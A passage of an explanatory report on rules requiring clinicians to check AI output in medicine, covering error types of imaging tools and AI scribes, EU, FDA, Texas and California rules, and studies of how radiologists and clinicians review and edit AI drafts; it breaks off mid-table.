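# Requiring clinicians to check AI output: effects on patient trust and clinical work

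## What it means to require a clinician's check

Artificial intelligence (AI) software now marks suspicious areas on medical scans, drafts clinical notes and replies to patients, and suggests diagnoses and treatments. Hospitals, regulators and professional bodies often allow its use only if a clinician checks its output before it affects a patient. A rule that sets this condition is a verification requirement. Much of the medical literature calls this arrangement "clinician in the loop", a phrase from engineering.

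*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a routine case. A hormone specialist uses ultrasound to examine a patient's thyroid, a gland in the neck, and finds a nodule (a small lump) that the specialist judges to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious of cancer. Suppose the hospital requires the specialist to accept or reject the flag before it can lead to a biopsy or an entry in the record. Accepting it could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care, while rejecting it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and justifying the lack of a biopsy. If the specialist rejects the flag and the tool was right, the patient's cancer goes untreated for longer and the specialist may be liable for the delay.

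Such cases can arise often. Up to half of people who have any neck imaging have a thyroid nodule, according to *The AI "goalkeeper"*, a patient summary in Clinical Thyroidology for the Public, and doctors using ultrasound do not always agree on who needs a biopsy.

### A gate before the output takes effect

A verification requirement is a rule that a clinician must check an AI output before anyone acts on it, sends it or files it. Checking means that the clinician examines the output and can change it. An AI output is anything the system gives the clinician to check, such as a mark on an image, a risk score, a draft text or a recommendation. *Clinical AI in Radiology* gives nearly the same definition for scans. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* goes further for language models, the software behind most drafted text. It says a qualified clinician should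 review, edit and validate every clinically relevant output and take full responsibility for it.

A useful test of timing is what happens if the human does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the human's approval a "gate" if no output can take effect without it. If the system carries on by default and the human can only stop or change it, the human has a "switch". Only a gate satisfies a verification requirement. For example, a draft reply that waits until the doctor presses "send" is behind a gate. If the same reply goes out after ten minutes unless the doctor cancels it, the doctor has only a switch, even though the text and the screen are the same.

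It also matters which step must wait for the clinician's check. The thyroid tool draws its mark before a clinician checks anything, but the biopsy and the report must wait. An early-warning system in intensive care also raises its alerts unprompted, so a verification requirement can govern only what the staff do next.

People often mistake a clinician's presence for a check. A clinician can click "approve" on every output without reading any of them, and Baum and Laux point out that such a clinician provides no oversight. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* says that clinicians need enough information and opportunity to understand an output, intervene, and reverse its consequences. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen name four conditions in a commentary that Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises. The clinician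 must know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge them, and be able in practice to intervene. A specialist who saw only the word "suspicious", and not the ultrasound images, could accept or reject that label but could hardly check it.

A hospital can write these conditions down. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* lists what a specified check should include: who reviews, when, with what information, with what power to override, and how the reviewer documents the result. In the thyroid case, the examining specialist might check the mark before filing the report, with the images and the patient's history at hand. The specialist would be free to remove the mark and would record the reason for the decision.

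Legal responsibility for harm is separate from the check itself. A clinician may be responsible for an output that nobody examined, or may share responsibility with others despite having checked carefully. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* notes that hospitals may be liable if they deploy unsafe tools or fail to train staff, and developers may be liable if the system is flawed. A signature is poor evidence that a clinician examined the output, and *Beyond Automation* objects to rules that allocate responsibility simply by putting a human signature at the end of an algorithmic pathway.

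A hospital can also monitor a tool's overall performance. If it audits its thyroid tool every month, it learns how often the tool errs and can adjust or withdraw it, but by then the audited outputs have already affected patients. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2026) treats the individual check as one of several layers of governance. Central bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration review some products, hospitals assess whether a product works in their own setting, and clinicians judge whether it works for the individual patient. Price considers this last task a heavy burden for which clinicians are poorly prepared. The layers also catch different errors. An audit can reveal that a tool misses one type of cancer, a pattern no single doctor would see often enough to notice, but only someone who knows the patient can see that a generally sound recommendation does not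 fit.

### Four kinds of output and their errors

An AI finding is a claim about the patient, such as that a nodule looks malignant. Findings on images are the most familiar kind. The tool can mark a harmless cyst or leave a cancer unmarked. Clinicians who check only the marks will miss an unmarked cancer, so a required check has to cover the whole image.

In ultrasound, errors may also come from the person holding the probe. The trial *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* found that the AI's diagnostic accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, although the patients and machines were the same. When the same clinician does the scan and checks the AI's output, the check is not fully independent, because the clinician's scanning affects that output.

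An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had physicians at the University of California, Davis, rate 356 draft notes from a pilot in the summer of 2024. Omissions were the most common error, found in 18% of the notes. Hallucinations, or statements about things nobody had discussed, appeared in 11.5%. Accidental inclusions, in which the software misattributed or wrongly included something that was said, appeared in 9.3%. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own. Another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and a third left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. The physicians judged that 19 notes contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. They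 were rating notes of their own consultations, and any errors they overlooked are missing from these figures.

Small errors can matter as much as invented passages. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a video-enabled scribe on simulated medication histories. The scribe got only 46 of 2,160 items wrong, but those errors included recording a prawn allergy as no known allergy and a 145 mg medicine as 160 mg.

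Software that drafts replies to patients' messages has to work out who is writing as well as what to answer. Parents often write from a child's account, and a reply that mistakes the parent for the patient may reveal something a teenager told the doctor in confidence. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test by Tse and colleagues on messages about patients aged 12 to 17. GPT-4, now an old model, recognised the parent or other proxy in 76% of the messages that proxies had written, and disclosed unsolicited confidential information in fewer than 1% of cases. A draft might also omit something important, for example by answering a request for a repeat prescription but ignoring the chest pain mentioned in the patient's last line.

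Diagnostic and treatment recommendations can be wrong or incomplete. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* reports that GPT-4 missed several clinically significant drug interactions in simulated scenarios. A recommendation can also be right for most patients but wrong for a particular patient. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of a system that calculates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions will be available. That estimate does not hold for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows the patient should adjust it.

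Some AI outputs can be checked against a firmer standard than others. Pathology can often settle whether a nodule was malignant. For a draft note, Taylor and colleagues defined an omission as information the physician would have included without the AI, so the person checking the note also sets the standard. Experts can disagree about images too. Gitau (2026) notes in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that experienced haematologists may classify the same borderline bone marrow cell differently.

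### False alarms, missed cases and how to count them

Four counts describe performance when an AI tool's output is a yes or no answer. In *Optimizing Thyroid Nodule Management With Artificial Intelligence*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran an AI tool on ultrasound images of 4,572 thyroid nodules from two Chinese hospitals. Radiologists had already judged all the nodules suspicious and sent them for biopsy, so the researchers could compare the tool's answers with confirmed diagnoses.

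| | Cancer | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI result: malignant | 1,315 (true positives) | 415 (false positives) | 1,730 |
| AI result: benign | 123 (false negatives) | 2,719 (true negatives) | 2,842 |
| Total | 1,438 | 3,134 | 4,572 |

A false positive is a false alarm, and a false negative is a missed case. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the tool flags, here 1,315 of 1,438, or 91.4%. Specificity is the share of benign nodules that it clears, here 2,719 of 3,134, or 86.8%.

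The specialist in the opening case does not know whether the nodule is malignant, only that the tool has flagged it. In this sample, 415 of the 1,730 flagged nodules were benign, about one in four. That share depends heavily on how common cancer is among the patients. If only 50 of every 1,000 nodules were malignant, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the tool would flag roughly 170 of the 1,000. About 46 of those would be cancers, so nearly three flags in four would be false alarms. A clinician in that clinic should reject most of the flags, but it would be difficult to do so without also rejecting some of the 46 cancers.

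Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can hide this problem. In the same imaginary clinic, a tool that labeled every nodule benign would be 95% accurate but find no cancer. Gitau makes the point with bone marrow samples, in which the cells that determine the diagnosis may make up only 1 to 15% of the total.

Seeing a tool's answer can change a clinician's own judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough scrutiny. *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the first descriptions of it to aviation research. It can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice or, as *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains, to do nothing because the software gave no prompt.

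### What the check is for, and what it costs

The check is mainly meant to catch errors before they reach the patient, keep patients' trust, and establish who is responsible for the result.

The most obvious purpose of a clinician's check is to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues describe a case from outside medicine, in which the state of Michigan used an automated system to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so review may not account for the whole difference, and many errors remained even after it.

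Patients say they want a clinician involved. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered it necessary to have oversight by an endoscopist, a doctor who examines the gut with a camera. The survey measured what patients expect, and is weaker evidence of whether a check would change how much they trust a particular result. Responsibility also matters, because an injured patient needs to know whom to hold accountable and a clinician needs to know what they are accepting when they sign off. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that requiring a clinician's check moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors.

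Checking AI output takes clinicians' time, and most of that time goes on outputs that were right. The thyroid tool gave the correct answer for 4,034 of the 4,572 nodules, so a perfect checker would have changed only the other 538. The 31 physicians in the California pilot produced 7,545 notes with the AI scribe in two months. At an assumed one minute of proofreading per note, that is about 126 hours. Checking can also take back some of the time that software saves on drafting. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that nearly all AI-drafted replies in real pilots needed edits and that measured time savings were inconsistent.

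A clinician's check can serve one purpose and fail another. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons a regulator might want a human in the loop, including preserving people's dignity, slowing a process down and giving someone to blame, and stress that not all of them aim at accuracy. In medicine, a hurried approval may reassure the patient and put a name on the record while catching almost no errors. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in the Lancet viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) that having a clinician in the loop usually works this way, providing symbolic reassurance more than protection. Conversely, a careful check that patients never hear about could prevent many errors but do little for their trust.

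Each purpose therefore needs its own evidence. Showing that clinicians catch errors requires studies in which researchers know which outputs were wrong. Claims about trust need studies of patients, preferably ones that compare checked with unchecked results. Responsibility depends partly on the law and partly on how people assign blame after harm, and a high rate of caught errors would not show who is legally responsible or whom people would blame.

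## Rules that require the check and what they count as one

Clinicians' duty to check AI output comes from a mix of product regulation, state health law, professional policy and guidance for hospitals, not from a single law. The EU and US federal rules apply mainly to the companies that make the software, which must build products that a person can check. The Texas and California laws and the professional policies apply to the clinicians and clinics that use the software.

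### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and most of its detailed duties concern systems it classes as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation. They must also be able to stop the system and "remain aware" of automation bias.

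These are all abilities, and Article 14 does not oblige the overseer to look at any particular output before it takes effect. In Baum and Laux's terms, a system with only a switch could therefore comply. The article does include a gate for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with exceptions for policing and border control. The Act does not require this confirmation when a system flags a suspected tumour.

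Hospitals are "deployers", organisations that use a system someone else has developed. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, though these people need not be clinicians. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use, which may matter more in practice. If the manufacturer's instructions for the thyroid tool told the examining doctor to confirm each flag before reporting it, the hospital would have to comply, so those instructions would in effect make an individual check a requirement under the Act.

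Neither article requires evidence that anyone examined a medical output. Hospitals must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, but these may record only what the software did.

The Act does not define effective oversight, so researchers have tried to. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues note that what oversight should entail is typically unspecified, and propose judging it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They apply their framework to a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. In that example, the radiologist who reviews the tool's flags is a user, and the overseers are a senior radiologist who audits decisions and safety officers who watch for declining performance. Elsewhere they count a radiologist correcting an AI-written report as real-time oversight. A hospital could therefore describe either auditing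 and monitoring or correcting reports as human oversight, although only correcting reports checks the output before it affects the patient.

According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the clause on automation bias is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and the Act names no other. They object that the duty to enable awareness falls on the provider, while the hospital controls many causes of the bias, such as workload and how the workplace is organised. They also object that the clause requires only awareness, since a doctor can know about automation bias and still show it. They add that enforcement would be difficult, because proving that an overseer relied too heavily on the software usually requires knowing what the right decision was. They suggest that the technical standards now being written for the Act should refer to current research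 on the bias. That would give inspectors firmer criteria to apply, though the standards would need regular updating.

### When the European duties begin

These duties do not yet apply to medical AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and set two dates:

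- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, as listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes emergency patient triage.
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are, or are safety components of, products that other EU laws already regulate, as listed in Annex I.

Medical devices are in Annex I, so the date for most AI in medical devices is 2 August 2028, moved from 2 August 2027. The law firm Arthur Cox confirms this reading in *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*.

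A device is high-risk on this route only if an outside body must assess it before sale. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that this covers the vast majority of AI devices, including diagnostic imaging software. Devices that manufacturers may certify themselves can fall outside the high-risk category. Drafting software that is not a medical device can too, so Article 14 may never apply to some of the tools whose text doctors sign every day.

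The Act will apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus preamble, this exemption covers a type and model, not just the units already sold. A hospital could therefore buy a new copy of an unchanged 2027 product in 2029 without Article 14 applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, and this deadline may cover many public hospitals.

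The duties could also be narrowed before they take effect. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and it may then limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for those products. This could limit the designer's duty under Article 14 but not the hospital's under Article 26. Taylor Wessing also describes a Commission proposal of December 2025 that would make medical device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent.

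### The FDA and independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress removed some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exemption. The agency issued this version on 29 January 2026 to replace one from 6 January. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding.

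Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) gives the first, which is that the software must not be intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain signals, such as those from laboratory diagnostic devices. That rules out the thyroid tool and most other software that produces AI findings from scans. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives the other three. The software must display, analyse or print medical information. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also be intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

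To meet this last criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. It also recommends a plain-language account of how the maker developed and validated the algorithm. Suppose a program suggests a lower dose of a drug. A doctor who sees only the new dose can just accept or refuse it, but one who also sees the patient's kidney results, the guideline the program applied and the kind of patient it was tested on can work through the reasoning and perhaps settle on a different dose.

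According to the National Law Review, the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether independent review is possible. A doctor choosing a long-term blood pressure medicine has time to read an explanation, but a doctor responding to an alarm about a collapsing patient may not.

Software that meets all four criteria is not a device, and its maker does not need the FDA's permission to sell it. The clinician's ability to review the basis of each recommendation takes the place of the agency's own review. The exemption depends on what the maker intended and built. It places no duty on the doctor, so a doctor who accepts every suggestion without opening the explanation breaks no FDA rule.

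Language models also make checking harder because the explanation a model gives for its recommendation is itself generated text, and may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer, as emergency physician Sam Ashoo points out in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026). A doctor could read the explanation carefully without reviewing the real basis of the recommendation. Ashoo divides checking such an answer into steps. The doctor has to confirm that the cited sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them, then that the model has interpreted them correctly, and then that the conclusion follows from them and fits the patient. The first step is quick, but the last could mean redoing the original work.

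### Texas and California

Texas Senate Bill 1188, passed in 2025 and in force since 1 September of that year, regulates clinicians directly. It allows health care practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's record, under conditions that include reviewing all AI-created records. The review must be consistent with the medical records standards of the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors. Practitioners must also tell patients that they use AI. Civil penalties range from $5,000 to $250,000 per violation.

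The bill specifies who must do the review, and it covers "all records", so checking a sample is not enough. It does not state that the review must happen before the record is filed or anyone acts on it. The review condition is in a provision about diagnostic use, so a doctor who uses an AI scribe only to write up consultations might argue that it does not apply. The bill does not require any particular proof of review and leaves the standard to the Board.

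California's Assembly Bill 3030 has been in force since 1 January 2025. When a health facility, clinic or physician's office uses generative AI to write a message to a patient about their clinical information, the message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. In a letter or email, the disclaimer must appear prominently at the beginning. The law exempts messages about appointments, bills and other administrative matters, and any message that a licensed or certified human provider has "read and reviewed".

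Under California's law, a clinic can either send an unchecked AI reply about a patient's test results with the disclaimer at the top, or have a nurse or doctor read the reply and send it without mentioning AI. The law therefore does not strictly require a check. In Texas, a doctor who uses AI for diagnosis must both review the records and tell the patient that AI was used.

The California exemption is sensible in principle, because a message that a doctor has read, corrected and adopted is arguably the doctor's own, like a letter typed by a secretary. But this holds only if the doctor actually read the draft. A patient who receives a message without a disclaimer cannot tell whether the doctor rewrote half of it or sent it immediately, and a busy clinic has a reason to prefer quick approval to a disclaimer that patients might dislike. The law does not require a record of the review, though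 physicians who break the law answer to the state's medical boards.

### Professional policy

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline US doctors, published a policy on AI in clinical practice in April 2024. In the passage Ashoo quotes, the Federation says the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any resulting harm. It acknowledges that physicians may be unable to explain precisely how a complex system reached its recommendation, but says they must still interpret the output and justify their own decision. Ashoo was still citing the policy as the Federation's position at the end of October 2026.

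The policy is advice to the boards, and each state decides what to adopt. It specifies who is responsible after something goes wrong but leaves the physician to decide how much checking that responsibility requires. Researchers have used experiments to study the separate question of how the public assigns blame after an error.

### Guidance on AI scribes

The most detailed instructions on checking concern AI scribes. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official English-language documents from regulators, governments and health systems that are relevant to the use of scribes. Only 13 dealt directly with scribes or AI-written clinical notes. The other 61 covered related subjects such as medical devices, privacy and public-sector AI, and Atiku did not treat them as rules about scribes.

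Atiku found that the 13 direct documents agreed most clearly on checking by the clinician, which was their central safeguard. They treat the AI's text as a draft until a clinician reviews and approves it. Atiku calls this the "drafting fiction", by analogy with legal fictions, and does not mean that anyone is lying. Under this convention, a single approval lets a hospital reassure patients, keep its records in order and hold a professional responsible.

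The documents differ on what the check involves. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health requires the clinician to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete", which covers omissions as well as false statements. Ontario's privacy commissioner requires review "for accuracy" before a note enters the record. The commissioner also wants the software to flag unreviewed text and block its disclosure until someone has reviewed it. Shared Health Manitoba has clinicians label notes with the name of the scribe that generated them. In a leaflet, the Royal Devon hospital trust in England promises patients that clinicians will "always review the notes".

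They also differ on which errors the clinician should look for. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care warns of invented diagnoses, missing treatment steps and confusion between "medication" and "mediation". A Welsh health board warns of "does" turning into "does not", and NHS England mentions automation bias. These call for different kinds of attention. A doctor may spot an invented diagnosis quickly, but an added "not" is easy to overlook, and the doctor has to remember what the patient said to notice an omission.

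Few of the direct documents state how long a careful review should take or how clinics should protect the time for it. Atiku found that the guidance is just as vague about whether the clinician should compare the note with memory, the transcript, the audio recording or the patient's own account. A check against memory is quick but weak if the doctor signs notes at the end of the day, and a check against the audio could take as long as the consultation. The documents also do not agree on what evidence of the review to keep. Atiku recommends that future guidance define a reasonable standard for the check and set aside time for it.

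The errors may also change. A health technology centre in south-west England tested several scribes and found errors in summaries from all of them. It also noted that accuracy varied over time because suppliers kept updating their software. A doctor who has learned which errors one version tends to make may look for the wrong ones after an update.

One person did all the coding in Atiku's study, so there is no measure of whether another reader would have classified the passages the same way. When re-checking the work, Atiku removed 344 of the 714 initial classifications, which suggests that the coding was careful but also that it involved a lot of judgement. The search excluded guidance from membership bodies such as the Royal College of General Practitioners and the British Medical Association, which might offer more practical advice. The study also examined only documents, so it cannot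 show what clinicians do.

### Would a two-second glance comply?

A doctor who approves a 150-word AI draft two seconds after opening it has had time to read about eight words, at an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute. The table shows what each rule requires.

| Rule | Who must check, and when | Proof of the check that the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People the hospital assigns; no check of each medical output | None |
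| FDA exemption | Nobody; the software must make review possible | None from the clinician |
| Texas SB 1188 | The practitioner; no deadline stated | None specified in the statute |
| California AB 3030 | A licensed or certified provider, if the message is to go out without a disclaimer | None |
| Federation of State Medical Boards | The physician, who is responsible for any use of AI | None specified in the passage quoted above |
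| Ontario scribe guidance | The clinician, before the note enters the record | Software flags unreviewed text |

The glance alone would probably not break the EU rules, even once they apply, unless the provider's instructions called for a proper review. The hospital might be more exposed than the doctor. If it scheduled so many outputs that staff had only two seconds for each, it would struggle to argue that it had given its overseers the "necessary support". Similarly, one hurried doctor does not change the software's status under the FDA exemption, but a product designed for decisions that leave no time to review its reasoning may not qualify.

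Under the Texas law, whether a brief look counts as a review depends on the Medical Board's standards. The statute sets no minimum, but a doctor who had read only eight words of a note would struggle to claim to have reviewed the record. Under the Federation's policy, the physician is responsible for the result regardless of how long they looked.

The scribe guidance is stricter as written, because a doctor cannot honestly confirm that a note is true, accurate and complete without reading it. But a click could still clear Ontario's flag if the software counts approval as review.

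California's law is clearest on this point because it exempts only messages that a provider has read. This doctor has not read the draft, so it should go out with the disclaimer. If the software recorded when the doctor opened and sent the message, a two-second gap would be good evidence of a violation, but the law does not require clinics to keep such a record.

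## What clinicians do when they check AI output

The rules mostly leave clinicians and software companies to decide how output is checked. The steps depend on the kind of output. A radiologist can compare a mark on a scan with the scan itself, while a doctor checking a draft note may have to rely on memory alone.

### Accepting or rejecting a mark on an image

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies a tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking arteries in the lungs. The tool analyses each scan as it joins the radiologists' queue. When it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and displays a bright orange alert, with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious area. Otherwise, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey indicator.

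To check an orange alert, the radiologist opens the full scan and examines the highlighted vessel. The patient has received a dye that makes blood vessels look bright white, so a clot appears as a dark area inside the vessel. The radiologist decides whether the dark area is a clot or something that resembles one, such as blurring from the patient's breathing, and writes the diagnosis in the report.

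The study covered 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists at a large academic health system. Radiologists agreed with the tool in 84% of cases when it flagged a clot and in 97% when it did not. They rejected 30% of the flagged clots in the first year but 12% by the second. They may have learned when the tool was reliable or started deferring to it, and the study cannot show which.

The software also logged how often radiologists hovered the cursor over an alert. Those who hovered over about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of the detected clots. Agreement was 81% both among those who rarely hovered and among those who hovered over nearly half of alerts. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who rarely hovered were bypassing the alerts, while those who hovered most were vetting them closely. If so, two radiologists can have the same rejection rate even though only one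 of them is checking the alerts.

The researchers worked out agreement by comparing the tool's results with the radiologists' written reports. Other software has the radiologist judge each AI finding. Microsoft's *Workflow Integrations* describes two ways in which PowerScribe, a program for writing radiology reports, can handle AI findings. In one, the program shows the findings one at a time and the radiologist accepts or rejects each. Only accepted findings go into the report, where the radiologist can still edit them. In the other, the program inserts all the findings into the report, the radiologist edits or deletes any that are wrong, and opening the viewer to see the AI's marks on the image is optional.

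The choice between accept and reject buttons and direct insertion matters most when the radiologist overlooks an AI finding. The finding stays out of the report if the radiologist has to accept it first, but stays in if the software inserts it directly. With direct insertion, the radiologist still has to complete the report and can remove any inserted sentence, but doesn't have to approve each one.

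For some AI output, being able to correct errors is more useful than only accepting or rejecting the result. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 imaging algorithms that the Mayo Clinic developed for its own use. Radiologists review the output of four of them in a viewer with buttons to accept, rework or reject it. One of the four outlines the kidneys and liver to measure their volume in patients with polycystic disease. If the outline is wrong, the radiologist can press "rework" to send it to a specialist for correction. Radiologists typically reject a result only when the scan is too noisy to measure. They can add accepted measurements to their reports, and the clinic labels the results as AI-generated.

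The records of these checks are incomplete. Imaging specialists correct the output of four more algorithms before a clinician inspects it, but for the remaining nine, staff review the output and the clinic records no formal response. Radiologists can also use a result they see in the viewer without pressing a button. Recorded clicks can also be mistakes. One new user who wanted the results of a kidney stone tool also clicked on those of a body composition tool, and the monitoring team noticed only because the weekly count was unusually high.

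Even when a clinician records a rejection, nobody may follow it up. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reports on a discussion at a European radiology congress in March 2026, where the consultant Sergey Morozov said that somebody should check what radiologists reject. Hugh Harvey, a radiologist, said busy colleagues were unlikely to search for a vendor's email address to report a single case. He put the discrepancy rate radiologists see at up to 5% to 10%, and said that many discrepancies are harmless but all need reporting. Some in the audience were reluctant to record a disagreement at all, in case it was used against them.

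A radiologist who is unsure can also ask a colleague. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a study in the UK's National Health Service (NHS), one radiologist described AI marks on young people's X-rays at the hila, where the airways and blood vessels enter the lungs. The radiologist would have called the images normal without the AI, but saved them and got a second opinion because of the marks.

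Draft guidance from the UK's Royal College of Radiologists recommends that the AI analysis be complete and available before a radiologist starts interpreting the images. This avoids reopening a finished report when a late result arrives. But it also makes it easier for the radiologist to see the AI's answer before forming their own view.

### Checking a report that the AI has drafted

Some AI tools mark suspected abnormalities, and the radiologist still writes the report. One is DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which received FDA clearance in September, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Newer tools use generative AI to draft the report. Three of them received "breakthrough device designation" from the FDA in 2026: Cognita CXR in March, Aidoc's First Read in June and Harrison.ai's drafting software in late November.

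According to Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, this designation offers a company more regular contact with the FDA, flexible trial design where appropriate and priority in review. It is not clearance and does not allow the company to sell the product. Mosaic Clinical Technologies, which owns Cognita, and Aidoc (2026) both describe their tools as investigational. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) describes Harrison.ai's tool the same way and adds that only 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation. Radiologists were nevertheless using some drafting tools by June, in research studies that ethics boards had approved.

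The designation can also cover much less than the product does. First Read would draft preliminary reports for more than 100 findings, but the designation covers only four life-threatening ones (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*).

A radiologist checking an AI mark on an image mainly has to decide whether the marked area is abnormal, but a single sentence in a drafted report can contain several claims to check. For example, if the draft reads, "The small left pleural effusion has increased since the previous X-ray," the radiologist has to confirm that there is fluid around the lung, that it is on the left and that the amount is small, then open the earlier X-ray to see whether the amount has increased. Harrison.ai's software also uses the patient's clinical history and earlier reports, so a thorough check may involve reading those as well.

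Amy Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, told Palmer that the models are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely, and can still invent findings. Louis Blankemeier, Cognita's chief executive, said the radiologist's job is shifting from dictating the report to quality control, editing and reviewing statements. He acknowledged that the length of some reports makes this very challenging.

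In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of six trainee radiologists and two medical students as they reported on chest X-rays. Each reader reported on the same 35 X-rays in three ways: in free text, on a blank template that listed the findings to look for, and on the same template prefilled with the AI's answers, which the reader could keep or change.

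The researchers compared the reports with the majority view of six expert radiologists, using a score on which 1 is perfect agreement. Readers scored 0.58 in free text, 0.60 with the blank template and 0.71 with the prefilled one. The AI alone scored 0.81. Readers therefore changed some of the AI's prefilled answers, and on balance their changes moved the reports further from the experts' view.

The readers' eyes made an average of 97 quick movements per X-ray with the prefilled template, 123 with the blank template and 205 with free text. Most of the drop from free text also occurred with the blank template, and the difference between the two templates was not statistically significant, so the drop seems to come mainly from filling in a form rather than from the AI's suggestions. With only eight readers, the study could easily have missed a smaller effect of the AI.

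Hospitals can also add a second check. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, one junior radiologist edited the AI's draft as needed, while another reported on the same images without AI. A senior radiologist then reviewed and revised both reports before the hospital issued a final one. The reports written with AI scored slightly higher for quality (4.36 versus 4.12).

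A radiologist's edits to an AI draft show which statements they changed, but not what they would have written without it. That is hard to know without a second, independent report, and most hospitals would not pay for two reports on every X-ray. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, a study of a drafting model in clinical use, acknowledges that it could not directly compare edited drafts with independent reports, so it used the radiologists as their own controls.

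### Editing a scribe's note

An AI scribe presents its draft note in sections, typically the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. The clinician chooses which sections to insert into the patient's record, edits them and signs the note. Clinicians check the draft mainly against their memory of the visit and the patient's existing chart. Most scribes cannot read the chart, so they can misspell a name that is already correct in the hospital's records.

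Hospitals can keep both the AI draft and the signed note, so researchers can see what clinicians changed. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with signed notes for 200 encounters at the University of California, Irvine. The notes came from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties, who used two commercial scribes. Software identified 1,804 changes, of which 855 replaced words, 556 added them and 393 deleted them. The researchers grouped these changes into 713 edited passages and classified each passage by subject.

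| Subject of the edit | Share of the 713 edited passages |
|---|---|
| Orders, such as tests and procedures | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |

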